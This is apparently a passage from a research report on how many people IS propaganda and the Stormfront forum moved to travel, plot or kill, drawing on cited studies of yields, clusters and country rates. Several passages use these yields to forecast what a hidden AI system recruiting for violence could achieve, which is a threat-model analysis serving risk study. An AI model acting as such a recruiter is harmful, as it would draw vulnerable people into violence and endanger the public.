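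Between 2014 and 2020 the flow fell by more than 99%. Applying the 2014 yield to an audience of the same size in 2020 would have overestimated recruitment by a factor of more than 150. During those years IS lost its territory, governments tightened borders and prosecuted more people, and platforms removed accounts. These changes happened at roughly the same time, so we cannot tell from the monthly figures how much each contributed.

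### Attackers at home

People could also act for IS without leaving home. Vidino and Marone counted 118 jihadist attacks in Europe and North America between 29 June 2014, when IS declared its caliphate, and 11 September 2022. France had 39, the United States 22 and Britain 17.

Britain had 0.26 jihadist attacks per million people, and the United States had 0.07. Per million viewers of the hostage videos, the rate was 1.4 to 17 in Britain and 0.4 to 1.8 in the United States. The number of attackers is somewhat higher than the number of attacks, because some attacks involved several people. But the count includes every jihadist attack, whether or not IS inspired it.

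Britain had one attack for every 50 people who joined IS, while the United States had about one for every three known arrivals. The American ratio may be higher because travel was so much harder for Americans that a larger share of those determined to act did so at home, but the American count of arrivals is also less complete. About one in ten IS-inspired attacks since July 2014 came from someone who had tried and failed to reach a conflict zone. None of the 12 Americans who had returned by early 2018 had carried out an attack in the United States.

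Attacks declined much less than travel. Vidino and Marone found an average of 1.4 attacks a month across the West in the three years to May 2017 and 1.1 a month afterwards, though the later attacks killed far fewer people. An attacker at home doesn't need an open border or a caliphate to move to. The number of attacks is therefore probably a better guide than travel to what a recruiter without territory could achieve, and it suggests a yield many times smaller than the one from the British travel figures.

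Counting foiled plots would raise the yield. *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists 27 attacks and 46 foiled plots between 2013 and 2019, so including the plots nearly triples the total. Some of the plotters might never have got as far as a plot on their own, since the Program on Extremism's tracker includes cases that investigators built with informants or undercover agents.

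Only 13 of those 73 attacks and plots involved online contact with a member of a foreign terrorist organisation. Contact also seems to have made detection more likely. Over 20 years, 17% of the American plots with direct contact of any kind ended in an attack, compared with 40% of those without it. Plots with foreign help may have been easier to discover because they were more ambitious, but the difference matters to any recruiter who must talk to operatives before they act.

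The number of attacks and plots in the United States has stayed low since IS lost its territory. CSIS counted eight attacks and ten foiled plots from the start of 2020 to 1 January 2025, when a man inspired by IS drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Recent arrest shows Islamic State’s continued relevance* (2026) reports eight IS-inspired plots and attacks in 2024 and seven in 2025. Six in each year involved a teenage suspect. The Anti-Defamation League, which counts Islamist extremist incidents more generally, found five in 2025 and five more by 8 September 2026. Five to eight incidents a year is roughly one per year for every 40 to 70 million Americans.

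## Did recruits come through the internet or through people they knew?

The yields in the previous section are the number of recruits divided by the number of people who saw IS's propaganda. Many of those recruits also had a brother, friend or local preacher who was already involved, so a recruiter without such contacts should expect a lower yield. How much lower depends on how many people joined through the internet alone.

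### Departures came in clusters

Several EU governments told Boutin and colleagues that 90% to 100% of their fighters came from large cities or suburbs. This is weak evidence by itself, because most European Muslims live in cities. But many fighters came from the same neighbourhoods, which suggested to Boutin and colleagues that extremist networks already existed there, or that friends left together or recruited each other from abroad.

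Some of the clusters were in small places. Dinslaken, a German town of about 70,000 people, sent more than a dozen fighters, and Wolfsburg, with about 120,000, sent up to 20, according to *German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq* (Reynolds, 2016). About 700 people left Germany for Syria and Iraq between early 2012 and late 2015, so both towns sent fighters at roughly 20 times the national rate.

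In Belgium, the researcher Pieter Van Ostaeyen counted at least 83 departures from Brussels, 66 from Antwerp and 28 from Vilvoorde, including people who tried to reach Syria and failed, according to The Brussels Times' *At least two Belgians still leave for Syria each week*. Vilvoorde has only about 42,000 inhabitants, so its departure rate per inhabitant was more than nine times that of Brussels. The town was in the area where the radical group Sharia4Belgium concentrated its recruitment, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy. The center's *Beyond the Caliphate* notes that remarkably few people left from Charleroi, although it is one of the country's largest cities.

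The pattern was similar in the Middle East. IS border officials filled in a registration form for each new arrival, and a defector later smuggled out thousands of them. *‘A Caliphate That Gathered’* (Rosenblatt, 2021) examined 2,090 forms from people who lived in the region and found that 75% of them came from areas with 11% of its population. Someone in one of those areas was about 24 times as likely to join as someone elsewhere in the region. In Libya, 85% of the fighters came from two cities. Tunisia was the exception, with so many recruitment hubs that no geographic pattern stood out.

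Online propaganda alone does not easily explain these clusters, because anyone with a phone could find it, in Charleroi as easily as in Vilvoorde. If exposure were enough, the number of departures from each town should be roughly proportional to its number of young Muslims. *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Hamid and Ariza, 2022) makes this point, as does Reynolds. If everyone in Germany had been equally likely to go, the expected number of departures from Dinslaken would have been about 0.6. Even if the Muslim share of the town's population were three times the national share, the expected number would have been under two.

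But clusters can form in other ways. Friends send each other links, so exposure may have been higher in some towns. Local conditions may also have pushed people towards IS independently of each other. New America's *All Jihad is Local* (2016), another analysis of the registration forms, found that provinces with high recruitment rates often had long histories of resisting the state. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether the recruits knew each other.

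### Who the recruits knew

Reynolds compiled profiles of 99 German fighters from press reports, blogs and IS's own publications, and mapped their contacts before they left. Of the 99, 71 knew at least one of the others. Adding recruiters, supporters and prominent preachers brought the number with a personal contact to 82. When Reynolds also counted membership of the same Salafist groups, 79 of the fighters belonged to a single network. (Salafism is a strict form of Sunni Islam, and most Salafists are not violent.)

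Reynolds then looked closely at the 20 fighters outside the network. Press reports confirmed that four of them, all women, had been in touch with recruiters on social media, and three more cases looked similar. Another four had probably met recruiters or fellow extremists in person, including a homeless man with no social media accounts. There was too little information to classify the other nine. Online recruitment therefore accounted for between 4% and 16% of the 99. In the published version, *Social Network Analysis of German Foreign Fighters in Syria and Iraq*, Reynolds and Hafez (2019) reported only "meager support" for the theory that social media had radicalised the fighters.

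Journalists may find it easier to identify members of known groups than people who leave alone, so the 99 could be better connected than the other 600 or so. But Germany's domestic intelligence service, which had access to police files, got a similar result. Of the fighters it studied, 79% had links to the Salafist scene and only 18% had travelled alone.

A more serious problem is that knowing another fighter doesn't show how someone was recruited. Twenty of the 99 belonged to Millatu Ibrahim, a group that started on the internet and later opened a mosque in Solingen, so some of the friendships in Reynolds's network may have begun online.

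The registration forms provide a separate test, because IS asked each arrival to name a referee who could vouch for them. In *Localism as Secrecy*, Rosenblatt (2020) compared the answers of 519 people who lived in Europe or had travelled there. Any two of them were 11 times more likely to share a referee if they came from the same country. There was no such effect among fighters from the Arabian Peninsula, where supporters could meet more openly. Rosenblatt concludes that European recruiters worked in small local groups to avoid the police, and that this secrecy kept the number of recruits down.

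In the European sample, 53% named a referee whom nobody else in the sample named. This is an upper limit on the share who had no companion, and the true share is probably much lower, because the leaked forms cover only some of the people who joined and two friends could have named different referees. The apparent conflict with the German findings may therefore not be real.

In one suburb of Tunis, 81% of documented recruits knew someone who had already gone to Syria to fight, according to Rosenblatt and Chowdhury Fink (2021), in *Foreign Fighters and U.S. Policy*. But the suburb sent so many fighters that plenty of people who stayed home must have known one too. None of these network studies included a comparison group of people who stayed, so we cannot use them to estimate how much knowing a fighter raised the chance of becoming one.

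### Sorting people by how they radicalised

Other researchers have tried to classify each person's route into extremism as online, offline or both. *Terrorism and the internet* (Binder and Kenyon, 2022) compares three such studies. Reinares and colleagues studied people Spanish police had arrested over jihadist activity. Hamid and Ariza studied jihadists who had carried out or plotted attacks in eight Western countries. Kenyon and colleagues studied convicted extremists of all ideologies in England and Wales.

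| Group | People | Online | Both | Offline | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested in Spain, 2013–2016 | 119 | 35% | 40% | 24% | Left out |
| Attackers and plotters in eight countries, 2014–2020 | 439 | 20% | 9% | 54% | 17% |
| Offenders in England and Wales | 235 | 12% | 48% | 40% | None |

Part of the gap between 35% and 20% comes from how people with an unknown history are counted. The 35% excludes 59 of the 178 people in the Spanish study for lack of information. Including them lowers the online share to about 24%.

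The three studies also defined online radicalisation differently. The Spanish figure covers only people who radicalised exclusively online, while Hamid and Ariza counted anyone who radicalised mostly online. A stricter definition should give a lower share, yet the Spanish share is the highest, so the kind of people in each study must also matter. Police can arrest someone for activity that falls far short of planning an attack, and some of that activity may take place entirely on a computer.

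The share of recruits who count as radicalised online depends on how researchers define online radicalisation. *Online radicalisation* (Whittaker, 2022) examined 201 IS cases in the United States. More than 90% of the people had used the internet in ways connected with their extremism, but only 17 (8%) had first entered jihadist circles through it, and only five (2%) might have radicalised entirely online. Researchers often don't say which definition they are using. *Online Radicalisation* (Mutton, Lewis and Marsden, 2023) cites a review in which only nine of 43 studies defined the term.

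Whittaker thinks the division between online and offline is false. Some of the Americans held viewing parties, where they watched a preacher's videos with friends and then talked about them. Classifying these people as either online or offline would leave out part of what happened. This is a good objection to using the categories to explain why someone became a terrorist. But a forecaster still needs to know how often people act without having met another extremist in person. That was rare in Whittaker's sample, where at least 167 of the 201 people had been active offline.

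People who radicalised online usually talked to others there too. Of the 85 in Hamid and Ariza's online group, 77 had been in contact with like-minded people or a recruiter. The other eight, 2% of the whole sample, had apparently seen propaganda without talking to anybody. Hamid and Ariza counted cases this way only when the authorities had publicly described them that way. The true number may therefore be higher, but most online recruits still had someone to talk to. An AI system could fill that role, but it could not replace a local friend who was also leaving for Syria.

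### Were online recruits less dangerous?

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales assess convicted extremists on three scales. Kenyon and colleagues compared what share of each group received the highest ratings.

| Scale | Online | Both | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: identifying with an extremist group or ideology | 32% | 67% | 50% |
| Intent: readiness to offend for the cause | 15% | 48% | 36% |
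| Capability: skills, knowledge, networks and training for terrorism | 5% | 22% | 41% |

The online group scored lowest on all three measures. But it had only about 28 people, so the 5% rated highly capable were one or two offenders. The capability scale is also partly circular, because it includes a person's networks, and people who radicalised offline usually had more contacts. A low capability rating also matters less to a recruiter who wants someone to rent a building than to one who wants someone to make a bomb.

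Hamid and Ariza found that 12% of those who radicalised mostly online completed an attack, compared with 29% of those who radicalised mostly offline. The offline share is about 2.4 times the online share, but they describe the offline group as three times more successful because they compare the ratios of completed to thwarted attacks. Attackers from the offline group killed 370 people and those from the online group killed seven, although a few very deadly attacks account for much of this difference.

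The online plotters may have been detected because they looked for help. Several approached someone on social media who turned out to be an informant or undercover officer. All eight people who had no social contact completed their attacks, though they killed nobody. A plotter who talks to no one leaves little evidence, so the authorities may never learn about those who give up. These eight cases therefore don't show that isolated people always succeed.

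Binder and Kenyon conclude that online radicalisation is a manageable threat. They estimate that the substantially dangerous people it produces make up no more than 2% of terrorists in the West, which looks slightly low. Of the 439 people in Hamid and Ariza's study, nine (2%) radicalised mostly online and completed an attack. Adding the eight without social contact brings the total to almost 4%.

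They also give reasons for greater concern. Some online offenders may be at an earlier stage than people with stronger connections. The mixed group, which had the highest ratings for engagement and intent, is becoming the norm. In the studies that tracked changes over time, the share of people who radicalised mainly online was growing.

Much of that growth is among the young. In Hamid and Ariza's data, 38% of minors had radicalised online, compared with 15% of adults. Relatives had recruited half of the minors who radicalised offline. Most of the evidence in Binder and Kenyon's review dates from 2010 to 2020, and suspects have become much younger since then. Most of the American plots and attacks that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted for 2024 and 2025 involved a teenager. If the age pattern has held, the online share among attackers is probably well above 20% now. However, age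 is only indirect evidence, because teenagers do more online generally.

### The yield from online recruits

The simplest way to estimate how many travellers IS recruited online is to multiply the total number of travellers by Reynolds's 4% to 16%. This is safest for Germany, where the total and the percentages cover the same group of people. Applying the range to Britain or the whole EU assumes that recruitment worked the same way there.

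| Population | All travellers | Per million | Recruited online | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (81 million) | 700 | 8.6 | 28 to 112 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| European Union (508 million) | about 4,100 | 8 | 160 to 660 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Britain (65 million) | 850 | 13 | 34 to 136 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| Britons who saw at least part of a hostage video (12.5 million) | 850 | 68 | 34 to 136 | 2.7 to 11 |

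The yield falls by a factor of six to 25. With the Spanish share of 35% instead, it would fall only by a factor of three, to 4.6 per million people in Britain. For the United States, Whittaker's cases suggest a share of 2% to 8%. Of the 300 Americans who travelled or tried to, that would be seven to 25 people, or 0.02 to 0.08 per million.

The yield is lower still for attacks at home. About 14% of the people who completed attacks in Hamid and Ariza's data had radicalised online. If the same share applies to Britain's 17 jihadist attacks between 2014 and 2022, online recruits carried out two or three of them, or roughly one attack for every 28 million inhabitants.

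Like the earlier yields, these include people who would have found another route to IS anyway. But they leave out some of the internet's effect, because people recruited online can then recruit their friends. Suppose each recruit persuades 0.8 friends on average. One person who joins through the internet then leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 recruits in total, including that person. A researcher would classify four of the five as joining through friends, though none of those four would have joined without the first.

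An AI system with no supporters on the ground would at first recruit at roughly the online yield. It could approach the total yield only if its recruits brought in people they knew, which would be harder if the system needed to stay hidden. Rosenblatt's comparison of Europe with the Arabian Peninsula suggests that secrecy limits how far recruitment can spread from person to person.

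## Why did some countries send far more fighters than others?

Relative to its Muslim population, Belgium sent about 12 times as many fighters to IS as the United States and nearly four times as many as Germany. People in all three countries could find the same propaganda online. Researchers have tried to explain these differences with national wealth, unemployment, political culture and hostility towards Muslims, but few of their findings have been supported by more than one study.

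*What Explains the Flow of Foreign Fighters to ISIS?* (Benmelech and Klor, 2018) makes the widest comparison. It uses counts that the Soufan Group, a security consultancy, published in December 2015, so some figures differ from those in earlier sections (760 for Britain instead of 850, for example). The table gives the paper's rates for eight countries, based on estimates of each country's Muslim population in 2010.

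| Country | Fighters | Per million inhabitants | Rank | Per 100,000 Muslims | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 470 | 42 | 3 | 70 | 1 |
| Tunisia | 6,000 | 546 | 1 | 55 | 2 |
| Denmark | 125 | 22 | 5 | 54 | 3 |
| France | 1,700 | 26 | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| Jordan | 2,000 | 303 | 2 | 31 | 5 |
| Britain | 760 | 12 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Germany | 760 | 9 | 7 | 19 | 7 |
| United States | 150 | 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

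Tunisia sent more than a thousand times as many fighters per inhabitant as the United States, but the highest rate per Muslim in the table is only 12 times the lowest. Most of the gap between Tunisia and the United States therefore comes from the Muslim share of each population, and the 12-fold difference in rates per Muslim still needs explaining.

Rates per Muslim are sensitive to errors in population estimates where there are few Muslims. Finland tops the full list at 159 fighters per 100,000 Muslims, because it had 70 fighters and only about 44,000 Muslims. If the true number of Muslims were 64,000, Finland's rate would fall by almost a third. An error of 20,000 in France's Muslim population would change the French rate by less than half a per cent.

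In *Beyond Syria and Iraq, the Islamic State's HR Files Illuminate Dangerous Trends* (War on the Rocks), the former FBI agent Clint Watts argues for dividing each country's fighters by its number of Sunni Muslims, since IS recruited only Sunnis. This would hardly change the table, because most Muslims in all eight countries are Sunni. It matters much more for Azerbaijan, where most Muslims are Shia. Watts ranked Azerbaijan ahead of Belgium and Denmark, while Benmelech and Klor ranked it 51st out of 65 by fighters per Muslim, though the two rankings also used different counts of fighters.

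Watts calls many of the published counts guesses, and correcting them can change the order of countries in the table. Benmelech and Klor acknowledge that the true French figure was probably about 1,000, which would lower France's rate to 20 per 100,000 Muslims and move it from fourth place to sixth. For Tunisia, Neumann estimated between 1,500 and 3,000 fighters in January 2015, or 14 to 27 per 100,000 Muslims. Some Tunisians left after then, but the government has also lowered its estimate from 6,000.

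### Wealth, inequality and ethnic diversity

Benmelech and Klor used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several factors while holding the others constant. Their main model has this form:

log(1 + fighters) = a + b₁ × log(Muslim population) + b₂ × log(income per person) + b₃ × ethnic diversity + other factors

Ethnic diversity here is the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. The table gives the coefficients for four sets of countries. For the last two sets, which include only countries with a known number of fighters above zero, the outcome is log(fighters). An asterisk marks results that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the factor had no effect.

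| Factor | 141 countries | 105 countries less than one-third Muslim | 60 countries with at least one fighter | 35 countries meeting both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim population (log) | 0.54* | 0.38* | 0.86* | 0.92* |
| Income per person (log) | 0.48* | 0.51* | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Ethnic diversity | −2.15* | −1.44* | −2.64* | −2.70 |
| Unemployment (percentage points) | 0.09* | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
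| Lack of political rights (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.18* | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

Countries with more Muslims sent more fighters. Richer countries also sent more. Among the 141 countries, one with 10% higher income per person sent about 5% more fighters. Benmelech and Klor got a similar result with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure from 0 to 1 that combines income, education and life expectancy. A country scoring 0.1 higher sent almost 80% more fighters. Income inequality had no clear effect in this model, but in another model, designed for counts, more unequal countries sent fewer fighters.

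Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Sweden sent over 900 fighters from a combined Muslim population of under 1.4 million, while India, Indonesia and Pakistan sent 793 from more than 560 million. Poor counting cannot explain this difference. Estimates for Pakistan range from 70 to Neumann's 500, but even using 500, the six European countries sent about 300 times as many fighters per Muslim resident.

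So national poverty does not seem to have increased recruitment, but this does not show that wealth did. People in rich countries could more easily afford to travel to Turkey, and their governments probably kept better records of who went. Some potential recruits in South Asia also had armed groups to join at home. Among countries that sent at least one fighter, the effect of income is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

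Benmelech and Klor think the explanation is that Muslim immigrants find it hard to integrate into ethnically homogeneous Western societies. If they are right, diversity should matter most in countries where Muslims are a minority. Yet the estimated effect of diversity is smaller in the 105 countries that are less than one-third Muslim than in the full sample. In the model designed for count data, the effect in those 105 countries has the opposite sign, though it is not statistically significant.

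They also conclude that political conditions made no difference, but this is hard to reconcile with their own results for all 141 countries, where those with fewer political rights sent more fighters. The economist Alan Krueger had found the same pattern among foreigners captured in Iraq in 2005. He also found that countries with large Muslim populations sent more fighters, but he found no relationship between a country's income and the number it sent.

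### Was there a French connection?

Soon after the Brussels attacks of March 2016, McCants and Meserole (2016) reported in *The French connection* that the best predictor of a country's recruitment rate was whether French was, or had been, a national language. Four of the five countries with the highest rates were French-speaking by this definition. McCants and Meserole suspected that the language was a proxy for France's strict approach to secularism, and noted that France and Belgium were the only European countries to ban the full veil in public schools.

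McCants and Meserole's ranking, which places France in Europe's top two, is doubtful. They took their counts of fighters from Neumann's research centre, ICSR, and recommended dividing them by each country's Muslim population. Dividing ICSR's January 2015 count by the population figures that Benmelech and Klor used gives France about 24 fighters per 100,000 Muslims, a lower rate than Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway and Sweden. McCants and Meserole may have excluded countries with few Muslims, but their essay does not explain how they arrived at the ranking.

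Watts used about 4,600 of IS's own personnel records to calculate recruitment rates for Britain, France and Germany. The rates were roughly equal, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that French political culture affected recruitment.

The method also made chance findings likely. McCants and Meserole tested over 1,000 combinations of factors, while ICSR had estimates for only 50 countries. Even if none of the combinations had a real effect, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. McCants and Meserole highlighted youth unemployment between 10% and 30%, and urbanisation between 60% and 80%, but nobody has shown that these ranges predict recruitment in new data. They called the results initial and admitted they might be "way off".

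Critics also objected to the idea of a single French political culture. The American Interest's *Misconnecting the Dots* (2016) points out that Lebanon, one of the four French-speaking countries, organises its state around religious divisions, and that Tunisia remained a leading source of fighters after an Islamist party came to power. Its suggestion that most of the Lebanese fighters belonged to Hezbollah, a Shia group, is less convincing, because ICSR counted only people who had joined Sunni groups.

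McCants and Meserole later came to see the French language as a sign of the political conflict over veil bans in 2010 and 2011, according to The Washington Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Radicalization in the French-Speaking World?* This explanation is more specific but rests on even fewer countries.

### Local hostility towards Muslims

Comparing places within countries avoids some of these problems, because there are far more places than countries. *From Isolation to Radicalization* (Mitts 2018) uses data on Twitter users in Belgium, Britain, France and Germany who ran or followed IS accounts. The main regressions covered 112,271 users in 2,655 localities. Mitts estimated where each user lived from the locations of their online contacts, and used the local vote for far-right parties as a measure of hostility towards Muslims.

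Where the far-right vote was one percentage point higher, users were about 6% more likely to appear on lists of IS activists compiled by hacking groups. That is about three more listed users per 10,000, because only about 0.5% of the sample were on the lists. Users also posted more about IS where the far-right vote was higher. In Britain, this link between the far-right vote and posting remained after Mitts controlled for the local share of Muslims, and places with a higher share of Muslims had slightly less pro-IS posting.

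Mitts does not claim to have shown that hostility caused the support. Local support for IS could increase the far-right vote, or something else could drive both. As a further test, she examined posts in the days around the Paris and Brussels attacks, a major IS video and a series of anti-Muslim marches. Posting about IS generally rose more where the far right was popular, but the difference was not significant for every measure. The rise did not vary in this way with the local unemployment rate.

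The outcome is also a poor measure of recruitment. Over 99% of the users were followers of IS accounts, and these followers included curious members of the public and opponents of the group. Some of the posts counted as pro-IS only discussed it, such as one about an Al Jazeera report from Raqqa, so people in far-right areas may just have talked about IS more. This objection applies less to the results for activists. But all the factors together explained less than 1% of the variation between users, so knowing the local far-right vote would barely help to predict which users supported IS.

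Still, two other studies are consistent with an effect of exclusion. Benmelech and Klor cite a study of 14 EU countries by the economist Philip Verwimp, which found more fighters where immigrants were further behind native residents in employment. Their own result on ethnic diversity may also reflect poor relations between Muslims and the majority. Each study measured those relations indirectly and in a different way, so the studies suggest that exclusion had an effect but do not replicate one another.

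### Unemployment and older networks

The evidence on unemployment is inconsistent. In Benmelech and Klor's data, higher unemployment predicted more fighters only when they included countries with large Muslim populations. In Mitts's data, it was associated with more posting about IS but not with more activists, and in Britain the link with posting disappeared when she added more controls. Most of the male French fighters interviewed by the journalist David Thomson had had jobs, according to The American Interest. The employment gap in Verwimp's study may matter more than the overall rate, since a country can have low unemployment while its immigrants struggle to find work.

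Watts attributes Tunisia's high rate to people who already knew how to get recruits to a war, a factor missing from all these regressions. IS's predecessor in Iraq recorded foreigners arriving in 2006 and 2007, and its records pointed to an established Tunisian network. Watts thinks this network recovered quickly after the 2011 revolution, when Tunisia's counterterrorism forces were weaker. Nobody has counted recruiters in enough countries to test this statistically, and it is hard to separate the effect of the network's recovery from that of weaker counterterrorism in a single country. But the theory fits the clusters of departures from particular towns, and it could explain why countries with similar economies had very different rates.

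### Why a country's average says little about its recruits

Even a reliable pattern across countries may not hold for the individuals within them. Statisticians call this the ecological inference problem. Suppose half the Muslims in a rich country are poor, and 60 per 100,000 of the poor Muslims join IS, compared with 20 per 100,000 of the others. The country's overall rate is 40 per 100,000. In a poorer country, 80% of Muslims are poor, and the rates are 12 for poor Muslims and 4 for the others, so the overall rate is about 10. The rich country's recruitment rate is about four times the poorer country's, yet in both countries poor Muslims are three times as likely to join as the others.

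*Explaining Recruitment to Extremism* (Cerina, Barrie and colleagues, 2023) compared people who joined IS with people who did not in nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa, by combining records of IS fighters with surveys of the general population. College-educated men in their early twenties with high social status were more likely than others to join. This finding agrees with the country-level evidence against poverty as a cause, but it may not apply to Europe, where some recruits had criminal records and came from poor backgrounds.

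Across all this work, the best-supported predictor of how many fighters a country sent is the size of its Muslim population, which mostly measures how many people IS could hope to recruit. Neither Krueger's study nor Benmelech and Klor's found that poor countries produce more fighters. Several kinds of evidence suggest that exclusion plays a role, but this support is weaker, and the evidence for an effect of French political culture is very poor.

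### What a single global yield would hide

About 30,000 people from at least 85 countries had joined IS by December 2015, or 19 for every million of the world's roughly 1.6 billion Muslims. At that rate, Belgium would have sent about 13 fighters and India about 3,300. Belgium sent 470 and India sent 23.

Differences in exposure explain some of this, because a much smaller share of Indians used the internet. They are less likely to explain the differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone could get online. Yet Belgium sent about 13 times as many fighters per Muslim as Italy did.

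Countries' recruitment rates also did not always carry over from one war to the next. Watts compared recruitment for Syria with that for the earlier war in Iraq and found that Europe's rate per Sunni Muslim had grown about 600-fold, while the rates for Libya and Yemen stayed flat. The size of the European increase is uncertain because the main records from Iraq covered a single entry route, but Europe's wealth and ethnic make-up changed far too little in those years to explain growth on anything like that scale. The countries where IS recruited most successfully may therefore be a poor guide to where another recruiter would succeed, especially an AI system with a different cause or none. A forecast for such a system should use a range of national yields. The gap between Belgium and Italy suggests a range of at least a factor of ten, even among rich countries with similar access to the message.

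## How much violence came from Stormfront's readers?

The audience figures for IS depend on what people told pollsters about videos they had seen. A web forum leaves a better record, because its users register accounts and their posts stay online for years. Stormfront has the longest such record on the far right. Don Black, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, launched the website in 1995 and added the forum in 2001.

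### Accounts, posters and silent readers

| Measure | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | January 2002 | 5,000 |
| Registered accounts | Early 2004 | 23,000 |
| Registered accounts (the forum's own claim) | February 2012 | 240,000 |
| Registered accounts | 2014 | 286,000 |
| Registered accounts | February 2017 | over 320,000 |
| Members logging in on a given day | 2014 | under 1,800 |
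| Accounts that had ever posted | 2001 to November 2024 | 97,430 |
| Accounts posting on an average day | 2018 to 2024 | 147 |
| Accounts that posted at least once | January to November 2024 | 1,784 |

Most of the registration figures come from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), an American civil rights organisation that monitors extremists. These figures overstate the membership because an account stays in the total after its owner leaves. Beirich's *White Homicide Worldwide*, the SPLC's 2014 investigation of the forum, notes that most accounts were inactive. Some people also had more than one account. At least three of the six killers discussed below had used several usernames.

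The counts of people who posted are more reliable. In *IYKYK*, De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected every public post up to November 2024. Fewer than a third of the registered accounts had ever posted, and half of those had posted three times or fewer. In a sample of about a million longer English posts from 2001 to 2015, the most active 10% of users wrote 80%.

Neither measure includes people who read without registering. Guests typically outnumbered registered users by ten to one, according to SPLC's *A Waning Storm* (2017), and *Fighting for Masculine Hegemony*, a study of arguments among the forum's users, puts guest visits at over 30,000 a day. But one person can visit every day, and some visits are automated. The forum's counter showed a record 282,293 users online on 30 November 2022, during a period when about 147 accounts posted each day. Automated traffic is a likelier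 explanation for that record than a sudden influx of readers.

### The count of killings

Beirich reported that Stormfront members had murdered close to 100 people in the previous five years. The article describes six killers from that period, who killed 92 people between them.

| Killer | Date | Deaths | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Poplawski | April 2009 | 3 | Police officers called to his home |
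| Curtis Maynard | April 2010 | 1 | His ex-wife |
| Anders Breivik | July 2011 | 77 | People at government offices and a youth camp in Norway |
| Jason Ready | May 2012 | 4 | His girlfriend, her daughter and granddaughter, and the daughter's fiancé |
| Luka Magnotta | May 2012 | 1 | A Chinese immigrant in Canada |
| Wade Page | August 2012 | 6 | People at a Sikh temple in the United States |

Breivik caused 84% of the deaths, and without him the total is 15. The death count therefore mostly reflects how lethal one attack was, so the number of killers is a better numerator for a conversion yield.

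Beirich does not state a rule for including cases, but judging by the examples, a case counted if the killer had registered an account at any point before the killing. Beirich calls the deaths bias-related, but the motive did not have to be political. Maynard and Ready killed partners, former partners and their relatives. The evidence of a racial motive in Magnotta's case is a complaint he had posted about white people being denied a country of their own. In its press release, the SPLC (2014) also attributed the deaths to "active users" of the forum, but not every case fits that description, since moderators had banned Maynard.

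The SPLC's older cases are weaker still. Beirich goes back to shootings in 1999 and 2000, when Stormfront was a website without a forum. SPLC's *Waning Storm* (2017) names Joseph Paul Franklin among the murderers who read or posted on the site, but Franklin's killings ended in 1980, 15 years before the site existed.

Techdirt reported that a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC for fraud in April 2026 over secret payments to informants in extremist groups. The SPLC denies the charges, which don't directly affect its count of killings. The killings are on the public record, but the way the SPLC connected them to the forum is a weak point.

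### Killers per account and per poster

The table divides three versions of the count of killers by the sizes of three audiences. The estimate for readers assumes that for every account, ten people read the forum without registering, which extends the SPLC's ratio of guests to users well beyond what the SPLC measured. All results are in killers per million over about five years.

| Who counts | Killers | Per million registered accounts (286,000) | Per million accounts that ever posted (97,430) | Per million readers (about 3.1 million) |
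|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 | 21 | 62 | 1.9 |
| Without Maynard and Ready | 4 | 14 | 41 | 1.3 |
| Breivik, Page and Poplawski | 3 | 10 | 31 | 1.0 |

The rates per poster are slightly too low, because some of the 97,430 first posted after 2014. Including Poplawski in the last row is debatable, since the police he shot had come because of an argument with his mother. Different people log in on different days, so the number who used the forum over five years was much larger than the 1,800 who logged in each day. Dividing by 1,800 therefore overstates the rate, giving one killer for every 300 members.

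Black replied to the SPLC that any big site is likely to have "a few unstable people", Rothkopf reports in *Your Guide to Stormfront, the White Supremacist Porta Potty of the Internet*. The base rate for ordinary murder supports his claim. A group of 97,430 people would commit about 24 murders in five years at the American rate of about five per 100,000 people a year, and about five murders at a typical western European rate of one per 100,000. Fewer than half of Stormfront's visitors lived in the United States, so six killers is about as many as we would expect by chance, or fewer.

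Stormfront's members were much more likely than the public to commit political killings. If American adults in general had committed them at a rate of ten per million, there would have been about 2,400 such killers in those five years, and there were far fewer. But people joined because they already held racist views, so the high rate does not show that the forum changed them. For the same reason, the rate per account is a poor forecast for an AI system talking to the general public, who have not chosen it for its politics.

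### What the count misses

The SPLC's list includes no killers after 2012. It also leaves out foiled plots, people who read the forum without registering, and killers whose usernames nobody discovered. *Fighting for Masculine Hegemony* gives a later total of over 100 murders, but the SPLC's named cases add up to about the same number if those before 2009 are included.

The largest omission is probably violence that killed no one. To compare violent and non-violent users of one Stormfront sub-forum, the criminologist Ryan Scrivens and colleagues had to find out which anonymous users were violent. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, they relied on a former violent extremist who had been active in the North American movement for more than ten years. This person went through the list of users, picked out people of each type and explained every choice to the lead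 researcher.

This produced a sample with 50 violent users, all identified by one person from one sub-forum. Beirich, by comparison, named ten killers for the whole site since 1999. The sample cannot be used to calculate a yield, because the former extremist chose recognisable people and nobody knows how many of the others had been violent. The method also relies on one person's memory, and the data do not record what the violence was or when it happened.

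### Did heavy posting predict violence?

*Comparing Online Posting Typologies Among Violent and Nonviolent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens, 2022) sorted the 50 violent and 50 non-violent users by how they posted.

| Type of user | Violent | Non-violent |
|---|---|---|
| Dabblers (least active) | 21 | 14 |
| Engaged | 11 | 18 |
| Committed | 16 | 14 |
| Super-posters (most active) | 2 | 4 |

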